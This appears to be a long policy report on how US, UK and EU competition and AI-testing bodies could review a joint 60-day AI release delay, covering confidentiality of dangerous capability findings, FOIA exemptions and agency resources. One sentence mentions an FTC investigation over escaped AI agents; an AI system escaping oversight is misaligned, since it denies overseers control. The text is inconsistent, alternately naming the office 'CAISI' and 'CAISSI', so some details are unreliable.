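| The flaw and the steps of the attack | The public, and agency staff who don't need it | The agency's cyber specialist and the software's maker | When hospitals have installed the repair |

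If a page describes a security flaw that a model found and also gives a launch date, marking the whole page "confidential" would work badly. Rivals' security teams may need to know about the flaw, because their own models could find it too, but they don't need the launch date.

### How the finding moves through the agency

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects from disclosure. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from outside the government. Which exemption applies to a finding about a model's capabilities depends largely on how the agency obtained it.

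| Route into the agency | What keeps it from the public | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a delay under the July bill | Exemption 3, through the bill itself | Unclear |
| Formal demand by the Antitrust Division | Exemption 3, through the Antitrust Civil Process Act | Experts the Justice Department retains; most others only with the company's consent |
| Formal demand by the FTC | Exemption 3, through the FTC Act | Law-enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality |
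| Request for a business review letter | A request to withhold, if the company shows good cause | The public, by default |
| Documents a company volunteers to the Division | Usually Exemption 4 | Officials with a lawful reason |

Under its rules, the Justice Department puts a company's request for a business review, the reply and the supporting information in a public file unless the company gives a good reason to withhold something. Developers could instead file a notice under the bill, which would be kept almost entirely secret.

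The Department's rules make the company responsible for marking confidential passages when a document arrives, and a marking normally expires after ten years. Company lawyers have an incentive to mark everything, so the agency should ask for a reason and an expiry date for each marked passage. Careful marking also makes it much easier to comply with FOIA, which requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

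The agency should keep the attack steps on a computer with no network connection or, better, have its specialist read them at the developer's office without taking a copy. If a reviewer pastes one developer's filing into a rival's chatbot, the finding may end up on the rival's servers. An agency that uses AI to check filings therefore needs to run the model on computers it controls.

The agency lists who may open each part of a confidential finding and logs who opens it. An economist, for example, can estimate the cost of a delay without seeing the part that identifies the flawed program.

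The list can include outside experts too. The Antitrust Civil Process Act lets the Division show demanded documents to people it retains for antitrust enforcement. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and it expressly covers these retained experts. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. If an official instead called a professor informally, the professor would have no such duty and the official might be breaking the law.

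If a journalist requests the file, the agency generally has to tell the company and let it object to the release of material under Exemption 4. The FTC must give ten days' notice before it releases anything a company marked confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The company doesn't have to show that disclosure would hurt its business. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official can't release such material just because the public ought to know it.

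The agency's own test results have weaker protection. If its tester gets the hospital attack to work in 20 of 40 attempts, that result did not come from the company, so Exemption 4 may not cover it. FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information either. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected the Navy's use of an exemption for personnel rules to withhold maps of how far explosions at a weapons depot could reach. An exemption for law-enforcement records that could endanger someone's life might cover the hospital attack. Otherwise the agency may have to classify its result, and then most of its own staff couldn't read it.

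When the agency publishes its decision, it can describe the finding without revealing the company, the date, the tool or the flaw. It might write that at least one member's unreleased model broke into a realistic hospital network in more than a quarter of its attempts. The July bill may prohibit even this sentence, because the Division would have to withhold the notice "without discretion", along with anything derived from it that would reveal its substance. Read literally, this could stop the Division from explaining why it took no action against an agreement.

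When a case ends, a company can ask either agency to return the original documents it had to produce. This right is of little use for digital copies, and federal record-keeping law limits when officials can delete files. The attack steps could stay on government computers for years, which is another reason to read them at the developer's office.

None of these rules binds a private plaintiff. The subscribers in *Buist* could demand the same facts from the developers in court, where a judge can restrict who reads them.

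### Could the Justice Department ask CAISSI?

The July text of the U.S. Senate bill requires that notices be "used solely for the purpose of section 4", which covers injunctions. An injunction on safety grounds would need technical evidence, and the obvious people to ask for it are at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The bill neither permits nor forbids showing them the notice.

The wording restricts how the government uses the notice and doesn't mention who may read it. If the Division asks CAISSI a technical question in order to decide whether to sue, it is arguably using the notice for the purpose of section 4. The Division would show the same notice to an expert witness from a university, so it would be odd to withhold it from the government's own testers.

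The opposing argument starts from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose secrecy wording the July bill closely follows. The 2015 Act expressly allows any federal agency to receive and use the shared information for listed purposes. The July bill has no such provision, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. A practical worry is that CAISSI tests the same developers' models, and a tester who read about the planning tool would want to try something similar. That might be good for safety, but it would be unrelated to an injunction.

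The permissive reading seems stronger, because the strict one would require the Attorney General to prove a technical claim without showing the evidence to the government's technical staff. But the question is still open, since Congress hasn't passed the bill and no court has interpreted it. A cautious government lawyer might well refuse to share the notice.

The strict reading could also be dangerous. If a notice described the flaw in the hospital software, the Division couldn't pass it to the government's cyber defence agency, because a warning to hospitals is not an injunction. The Division would have to rely on the developers to warn the hospitals.

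The Division and the developers could partly avoid this problem. The Division could ask CAISSI a question that reveals nothing from the notice, such as how long hospitals usually take to install an urgent repair. It could also borrow a CAISSI tester as a temporary employee. Or the developers could send CAISSI a copy of the notice themselves, although probably only Exemption 4 would protect that copy.

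Congress could settle the matter with one sentence of legislation. In Britain, the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime to disclose such business information without a legal ground, but a public authority may share it to help carry out its own functions. Anyone who receives it in confidence can't pass it on without the authority's agreement. A similar rule would let the Division consult CAISSI and stop CAISSI from using the finding elsewhere. The European Commission may use information from a competition investigation only for the purpose for which it was collected, so a similar question could arise between its competition department and its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI law.

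### How an agency can leak one rival's plans to another

An agency that hears from four competitors knows more about their plans than any of them does, and its questions can reveal those plans even if it shares no documents. For example, a reviewer who asks Developer A whether it would still want the delay if a comparable model came out on 20 March has revealed when Developer B hopes to launch. Reviewers can guard against this by asking each company only what they would have asked had they not read the others' filings.

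Separate submissions help protect confidential findings. The joint notice can contain the terms that all four developers already know, such as the threshold and the length of the delay. Each developer sends its scores, launch plans and attack details only to the agency, which discusses them only with that developer.

The agency also needs a wall between this review and its other cases. Someone who has read Developer A's forecasts shouldn't join an investigation of its next merger while the forecasts are still useful. A large agency can arrange this for lawyers. An agency with one machine-learning specialist can't, because every case about AI needs the same person. (Nor does a wall inside the agency help with staff who later go to work for a developer.)

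Agencies often publish combined figures to protect individual companies, but this works poorly when there are only a few companies. Suppose models from four developers have expected scores of 78, 73, 71 and 67, and the agency publishes the average, 72.25. The developer whose model scored 78 can calculate that the other three average about 70.3. With only two developers, the same calculation would reveal the rival's exact score.

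Disclosing a simple count can be worse. If the agency announces that three of the four models are above a threshold of 70, Developer D, whose model scored 67, learns that all three of its partners have to wait.

Until 2023, American health care guidance, which other industries often followed, gave a rough standard for sharing price and cost data safely. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. Four AI developers would be too few to meet this standard, and data that old would be useless for managing a 60-day delay. For this agreement, the agency should tell each developer only about its own model.

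Developers need their own information barriers to meet the bill's requirement for internal controls. Findings about AI capabilities are harder to contain than prices. A sales manager doesn't need a rival's test results, but a method that brings out a model's dangerous abilities may also make the model better at ordinary work. A safety researcher who learns about Developer A's planning tool can't forget it when a colleague asks for help with the next product. The safest course is to describe the dangerous ability without disclosing the method that brought it out.

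### The halt in published evaluations

In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The order came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models for the government.

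Senator Ted Budd objected to the pause in a 26 June letter to two senior officials, including Sean Cairncross, who was reportedly among those who had ordered it. Budd agreed that the government has to secure critical infrastructure, but asked it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

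The DeepSeek reports are a good argument against a blanket halt. Anyone, including attackers, can download those models, and a report on them doesn't reveal any American developer's launch plans. Officials could have withheld the instructions for an attack and still published the rest.

The centre had not resumed publication by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the government might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention. Outsiders have little evidence for either view because they have no reports to read.

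The advocacy group Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the unpublished rules of the government's voluntary testing programme and sued. The government promptly released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the records revealed the policy "very partly".

### The cryptography findings

In 2026, Anthropic published some of its AI-discovered attacks and withheld others, apparently depending on whether anyone relied on the affected system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks that did not affect systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher.

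Publication let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result was harder to check. A computer-verified proof helps with such results, but a human expert often still has to confirm that the theorem states what was intended.

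Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei reported that the findings had stayed secret for months. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

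There was a strong case for withholding the methods, because an attacker who had them could do a great deal of damage before organizations replaced their cryptography. Replacement is slow, and even these two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards until the first half of 2027.

But the vague warnings did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and one US official assured the public that nobody needed to hoard food.

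The government sought to limit research as well as disclosure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency was also considering requiring that it see significant findings first. Sam Altman thought it right for the government to decide "who sees what when" in this field. A company asked to stop work on a particular problem may guess that a competitor has solved it, so such requests can themselves leak information between rivals.

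The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports careful disclosure. She argues that when a discovery threatens systems in use, developers should coordinate with security agencies so that people have time to understand it and prepare a defence. But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

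Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the two developers' experience supports the argument. If Anthropic and OpenAI could each find weaknesses without the other's help, a foreign laboratory may be able to as well. Keeping a method secret gives the developers time for repairs, and a reviewer should ask how they are using that time.

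### Secrecy and sham safety claims

A developer that wants to delay a rival's launch has an incentive to call the danger too sensitive to discuss. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. If the agency also keeps those tests secret, it loses the help of academics, customers and excluded competitors, who might notice that a test is meaningless. Seeing unpublished evidence can change an expert's judgement, as it did when METR read the examples Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

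The agency can get much of this scrutiny without publishing information that would help someone carry out an attack. For the 60-day agreement, outsiders would need to know who belongs to it, what danger it addresses, how long the delay lasts, how the threshold works and who checked the tests. They don't need details of the flaw in the hospital software or of Developer A's planning tool.

Developers can also prove an ability without revealing the method. Independent experts could build a sealed network that the developer has never seen and see whether the model breaks in. To check a claimed weakness in cryptography, they could choose a small test key and ask the developer to recover it.

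A digital fingerprint can prove when a developer made a finding. The developer runs the secret report through a program that produces a short string of characters, the fingerprint, and publishes it. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint. When the developer releases the report, anyone can run the same program and confirm that the text hasn't changed. If the fingerprint was published before talks about a delay began, the developers didn't invent the danger afterwards to justify the agreement.

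Every withheld passage should also have a review date. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the same period would be a reasonable starting point for the hospital attack. The agency may need to withhold a finding about weak cryptography for years, and may have to keep more of it secret at the start, because attackers who learn only the name of the weak scheme will know where to look. In such a case the agency should show the evidence to several independent experts in confidence, since the public can't check it.

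The July bill would prevent the Division from publishing most of this itself, but its secrecy clause does not bind the developers. They could publish the terms of their agreement, with the dangerous details removed, on the day they file the notice. An honest group would lose little by doing so. If the four developers refused and couldn't say what harm publication would do, the agency should examine their purpose more closely.

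## What competition authorities and government AI offices can do today

Reviewing the 60-day agreement requires people who can test a model, people who can estimate the harm to customers, and the legal power to demand evidence. Competition authorities have the economists and the legal powers, but hardly anyone on their staff has tested a frontier model. CAISI, the main American testing office, can test models but can't demand evidence, and it has had no permanent head since July.

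### The American competition agencies

Under the July bill, the developers would send their notice to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Congress gave the Division $233 million for fiscal 2024, when it had roughly 800 staff, most of them lawyers. About 50 to 60 were economists with doctorates, who analyse mergers and cartels and help prepare cases for trial. Under the Biden administration, the Division also hired data scientists and a chief technologist, the computer scientist Laura Edelson, who has since returned to university research. These specialists could read code and work with large datasets, but the Division's technology cases were about search engines, phones and rents. There is no public record of the Division measuring what an AI model can do.

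The leadership of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has been unstable. In July 2025 the Department dismissed two of the Division's senior officials after a dispute over a merger settlement. One of them, Roger Alford, said publicly that lobbyists had influenced the outcome, and the Department denied it. Gail Slater, who headed the Division, left in February 2026. The bill sends notices to the head of the Division, so developers would be filing a sensitive document with an office whose priorities can change within weeks.

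The FTC had a budget of about $426 million in fiscal 2025, though much of that pays for consumer protection. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that the agency had started the fiscal year with 1,315 staff and would shrink to about 1,100. The agency then requested $384 million for 2026. Its Bureau of Economics has about 80 economists with doctorates. A separate Office of Technology, founded in 2023 with about a dozen technologists, helps the agency's lawyers with investigations.

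In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic). The FTC had ordered the companies to hand over contracts and internal documents, which it can do for a study without suspecting anyone of an offence. The staff found that some partnerships could give a cloud company sensitive technical and business information about its AI partner. Those findings are useful background for judging what rivals might learn from a safety agreement. But under the July bill the notice doesn't go to the FTC, so the staff who did this work would have no formal part in the review.

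### The British and European competition authorities

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a budget of roughly £120 million a year and had about 1,000 staff before it announced plans in 2025 to cut about a tenth of them. Its data and technology unit, the best-known team of its kind at a competition authority, had about 50 people by 2022, including data scientists, engineers and behavioural scientists.

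One of the unit's early projects changed how the CMA assessed Google's lead in search. A search engine improves by learning from the queries people type and the results they click. Google argued that extra data helps less as a search engine grows, which would mean that a smaller rival such as Microsoft's Bing isn't held back much by having less of it. For a market study that ended in 2020, the CMA obtained a week of British search records from both companies, and its data scientists compared the queries. Both companies saw plenty of the common queries, but Google saw many rare ones that never reached Bing. Rare queries matter because a search engine has the fewest examples of them to learn from. The records allowed the CMA to test Google's argument instead of choosing between the opinions of two competitors, and it concluded that Google's scale did help it give better results.

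A team like this could do much of the statistical work on the 60-day agreement. It could recalculate a developer's success rate from the individual attempts, or use daily sign-ups to estimate how much customers lost from the delay. It would need help with elicitation.

The CMA also has an unusual power, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, to require a company to carry out a particular test or demonstration. That would be very useful to a reviewer, but the power is part of a special regime for the most powerful digital companies and doesn't extend to ordinary cartel cases.

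The European Commission's competition department has about 900 staff, including a chief economist's team of around 30 and a small group of data specialists. Its inspectors can search a company's offices without warning, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The AdBlue case gave the department experience with an agreement about technical performance, although the size of an AdBlue tank is much easier to measure than the ability of an AI model.

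None of these four authorities has a standing arrangement to test unreleased models, and they might struggle to get one through their ordinary powers. The Antitrust Division can demand documents, written answers and testimony. Its lawyers could argue that a file of model weights is a document, but a developer would probably fight this for longer than the 60 days. If the Division won, it would need computers that could run the model and protect it from theft. The Division would do better to demand the test logs and let another office test the model.

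### CAISSI's tests

In the United States, the government AI office would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and reorganised it in June 2025. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, lists the six tasks he gave it. CAISI is to be the industry's main contact in government for AI testing, evaluate American and foreign models, make voluntary agreements with developers, and work on methods and standards with other agencies. Its own evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks are to be unclassified. None of the six tasks concerns competition.

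CAISI has agreements with all the developers that matter most for the 60-day agreement. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the first two to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the new agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. But developers don't have to supply such a version, so one that wanted to hide a weak result could decline.

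By May the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). That is impressive for a small office, but the total is little indication of their quality, since a quick run of an existing test and a month of careful elicitation both count as one evaluation. If CAISI did nearly all of this work after its first agreements, it completed roughly two evaluations a month. At that rate, testing the four developers' models during a 60-day delay would occupy the whole office throughout.

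CAISSI's budget explains the pace. It receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. IFP, a think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. IFP also calculates that CAISSI would have $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does.

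IFP's cost assumptions allow a rough estimate of how many people this money can pay for. IFP puts the full cost of one employee at about $350,000 a year and adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of that total for contracts and 8% for computing. Each employee therefore costs about $454,000 a year, so $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33, including managers and support staff. These are estimates from the budget, not a headcount, and the Associated Press reports that the office has lost staff.

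### Three directors in four months

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly during 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Burns was gone within days, and accounts of the departure differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing new-hire paperwork. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign, and the Associated Press describes a director "hired and then fired".

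The replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, would serve as acting director. Raman also runs the rest of NIST. As of November the office still had no permanent head.

This turnover would matter in a review because a developer that lends CAISSI an unreleased model has to trust the people in charge to protect it, and a court that hears CAISSI's test results will want to know who is responsible for them. Burns would have brought experience from inside two of the companies under review, which CAISSI most needs but which is also an obvious source of suspicion.

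### The June executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the leading roles in testing frontier models to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The Treasury, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA had 60 days to develop the classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the strongest models. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Commerce, acting through NIST, is only one of the offices the three lead agencies consult.

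Commerce was a late addition to the order's chain of consultation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, finds that a rejected draft from May didn't include it. The draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30.

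If a developer already gives the government 30 days with a model under the order, some of the 60 days in the agreement might have passed anyway, so the economist should leave those days out when estimating the agreement's cost and benefit. Under the order, the government and the developers also choose trusted partners to receive models early, which is much like the milder alternative of giving defenders early access. A reviewer could learn whether such access works if the agencies agreed to share the results.

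But the order gives nobody the power to make a developer take part, and it expressly rules out being read as authority for a licence or mandatory clearance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, describes the classified process as one against which companies may assess their models. The order gives the FTC no role, and its only instruction to the Attorney General is to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for hacking and related crimes. The NSA therefore has no instruction to share what it learns about a model's cyber ability with the officials who would review an agreement to delay that model.

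The three lead agencies, CISA, the Treasury and the NSA, have their own gaps. CISA is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, but according to IFP, the agency still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. The Treasury understands banks and has economists, but it isn't known for testing AI models. The NSA probably has the strongest cyber specialists of the three.

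### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its name follows an order from the week before that required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force reports to the President and the White House chief of staff.

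According to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026), the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the force must plan for threats from AI while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. A safety agreement that keeps out small competitors would be a good example of what the force is meant to prevent.

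The force can't approve or block an agreement, however, because it has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It could still influence a review. Clayton has publicly rejected a coordinated slowdown, saying that no American should think it a good strategy. Ferguson, whose agency is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over escaped AI agents, now serves under Clayton on the force. If the FTC challenged the 60-day agreement, the developers would say that the decision came from the White House. Ferguson's best response would be to publish reasons specific to the agreement's test, threshold and delay, because a general argument that America must stay ahead would support the developers' claim.

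### CAISSI's move towards the White House

CAISSI has been moving closer to the White House since the spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that around April Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the office: Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

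Critics fear that the office will lose its independence and soften its findings to suit the AI industry. In a review of a joint delay, pressure could just as easily work against the companies, because the President opposes a slowdown and a test showing that a model is dangerous would support one. Either way, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a result reflected the model or the policy. Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials behind the June halt in publication. If the reported dates are right, he had been helping to manage the office for about two months by then.

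Others argue that the office could gain influence and money. CAISSI had little of either at the Commerce Department, where it lost two directors in three months, and the June order gave it only a consulting role, through NIST. Officials who work near the people deciding AI policy are more likely to be heard. Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISSI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and the White House strongly influences the President's budget request to Congress.

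The evidence so far fits the critics' account better. As of November the office had not resumed publication, and its annual funding was still $10 million. The President's fiscal 2027 request would raise it to $27 million, but according to IFP the administration prepared that request before the release of Mythos, so the later move can't explain the increase. The fiscal 2028 request will be better evidence. If it includes a large increase and the office can publish again, the optimists will have been right. More money without publication would give the government better tests, but a court or a rival company would have no more reason to trust them.

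### Bills to put CAISSI into law

The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, and a future secretary could close it. Congress is considering several bills that would give it a firmer basis. One of them, H.R. 9363, sponsored by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would provide $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thinks the office needs close to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. OpenAI, whose models the office tests, has also asked for the office to get more money and support.

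IFP's more detailed estimate is similar. A limited version of the office would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. At the same cost per person as before, those budgets would pay for about 57 and 185 people. Before general overheads, developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, and monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations would cost another $13.7 million. Together, that is almost four times what Congress gives CAISI today.

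The cost could be higher than IFP estimates. IFP assumes that tests can run for many years without major updates, but METR's set of tasks was nearly too easy for the newest models by March. An office that has to replace its tests every year would need a permanent team to build them. The estimate also covers only the work in the administration's AI plan, which doesn't include helping a competition agency.

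CAISI could also get money from sources other than Congress. IFP points out that roughly 70% of NIST's laboratory account of about $1.1 billion is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move some of it to CAISI. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation could pay for fellowships and joint projects, but AI developers shouldn't fund the office that checks their claims.

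The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), introduced in April by Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would put CAISSI into law for six years but authorise only $10 million, for fiscal 2027. Congress would still have to provide that money in a separate spending law. The bill would give CAISSI no power to enforce anything or require a company to share data. It would also let the director of NIST run the office, as Raman does now, so it wouldn't guarantee a full-time head.

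One clause in Lieu's bill could complicate the review of a safety agreement. It bars federal, state and local agencies from using information that a company shares with the office "to regulate the activity of such entity". The clause is meant to encourage companies to cooperate, and it may well do so. But suppose CAISSI tested Developer A's model and found that it was much less dangerous than the company had said. The Antitrust Division would want to use that result to stop the delay, and Developer A would argue that an injunction regulates its activity. The Division could reply that enforcing a general law against cartels is different from regulation, and that a result from the government's own test isn't information the company shared. A court might accept either argument. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding an exception for competition cases, though some developers might then refuse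 to lend their models.

### UK AISI and the EU AI Office

Britain has the strongest testing body of the three governments. UK AISI, part of the government's science and technology department, has about £66 million a year. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models. The number of models isn't directly comparable with CAISI's 40 evaluations, since testers can evaluate one model several times. UK AISI's staff cover cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, and loss of control, and they do their own elicitation.

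UK AISI also publishes a good deal, including its estimate of the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models. Even the best-funded testers make serious mistakes, as when UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 affected real organisations.

UK AISI's main weakness is that it has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill, as CAISI does. Companies have reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and good relations with a government, but those reasons would be weaker if the results could be used against them in a cartel case. The CMA could ask UK AISI for help under British rules on sharing information, but it would have to consider whether UK AISI might lose access to the next model as a result.

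The European Union's AI Office depends less on goodwill. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, policy staff and people who promote the use of AI, so only some of them can test a model.

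On paper, the Commission comes closest to having everything a reviewer needs, because it houses both the AI Office and the competition department. But the AI Office can order an evaluation only to check compliance with the AI Act or to investigate serious risks from a model. The competition department can't use that power for a cartel case, and it has its own limits on sharing what it collects. The AI Office has also had only a few months to use its new powers, while UK AISI has been testing models since 2023.

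The table compares the seven bodies. The dates differ because the bodies don't report the same things at the same time. The competition authorities' budgets cover all their work, of which AI is a small part.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Specialists | Legal powers | Access to frontier models | Relevant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust Division | $233 million (fiscal 2024) | About 800 (2024) | 50 to 60 economists, a few data scientists | Can demand evidence and sue | No standing access | Cases on search, phones and rent software |
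| FTC | $426 million (fiscal 2025) | 1,315, falling to about 1,100 (2025) | About 80 economists, about a dozen technologists at first | Can demand evidence, sue and order studies | No standing access | Study of AI partnerships (2025) |
| CMA | About £120 million (2025) | About 1,000 before cuts (2025) | About 50 in the data unit (2022) | Can demand evidence and fine; can order tests in one regime | No standing access | Analysis of search records (2020) |
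| EU competition department | Part of the Commission's budget | About 900 (2025) | About 30 in the chief economist's team | Can search offices; Commission can fine up to 10% of turnover | No standing access | AdBlue cartel (2021) |
| CAISSI | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan (fiscal 2026) | Perhaps 22 to 33, estimated from the budget | Model testers | None | Voluntary, five developers | More than 40 evaluations (May 2026) |
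| UK AISI | About £66 million (2025) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Model testers and subject experts | None | Voluntary, including before release | More than 30 models (2025) |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 (2025) | Some model testers | Can demand evidence and evaluate models; Commission can fine up to 3% of turnover | Can require it under the AI Act | Enforcement began in August 2026 |

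### Who could review the 60-day agreement now

If the July bill became law and the four developers filed their notice tomorrow, the Antitrust Division could demand the early release plans and start on the economic questions at once, since this is close to its usual merger work. The FTC could do the same, and it has technologists to help read the technical documents. The Division would have to find a lawful way to involve those technologists.

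CAISI could judge whether the cyber test was sensible and repeat it on any model whose developer agreed. To do this, it would have to set aside most of its other work. For biological or nuclear questions it would need the Energy Department, whose laboratories carry out classified research and have three of the world's fastest supercomputers. The NSA could share what it knows about foreign developers.

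In Britain, the CMA could analyse the raw data and UK AISI could test the models, again with the developers' consent. The European Commission could examine the agreement's effect on customers and, under a separate law, the dangers of each model. Even if Congress exempted the agreement, the CMA and the Commission could still bring a cartel case against developers that sell the same models in Britain and Europe, because an American statute doesn't exempt anyone from British or European competition law.

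Some parts of the review are beyond all of these bodies. In the United States, nobody could test an unreleased model against its developer's wishes, so companies with something to hide would be the least likely to be tested independently. No competition authority could confirm on its own that the developer tested the model the agreement covers, or that the company's logs were complete. Auditors would need to work inside the company with its permission, as METR has done at Anthropic and OpenAI.

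None of these agencies has a tested method for estimating how much a 60-day delay changes the chance of a serious cyber-attack. UK AISI and the NSA could supply parts of the answer, but someone would have to combine them and compare the result with the Division's estimate of the cost to customers. No American official has that job today, and the July bill doesn't create it.

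## Secondments, temporary hires and conflicts of interest

The Antitrust Division has no record of testing frontier models, so if it received notice of the 60-day agreement, it would probably have to borrow someone who has tested them. In a secondment, someone works at an agency temporarily while remaining employed elsewhere. This lets the agency use an expert it couldn't afford to hire, or couldn't hire in time. But the people who best understand Developer A's models mostly work for Developer A and own its shares, and some of the others have moved to a rival.

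### Pay and hiring times

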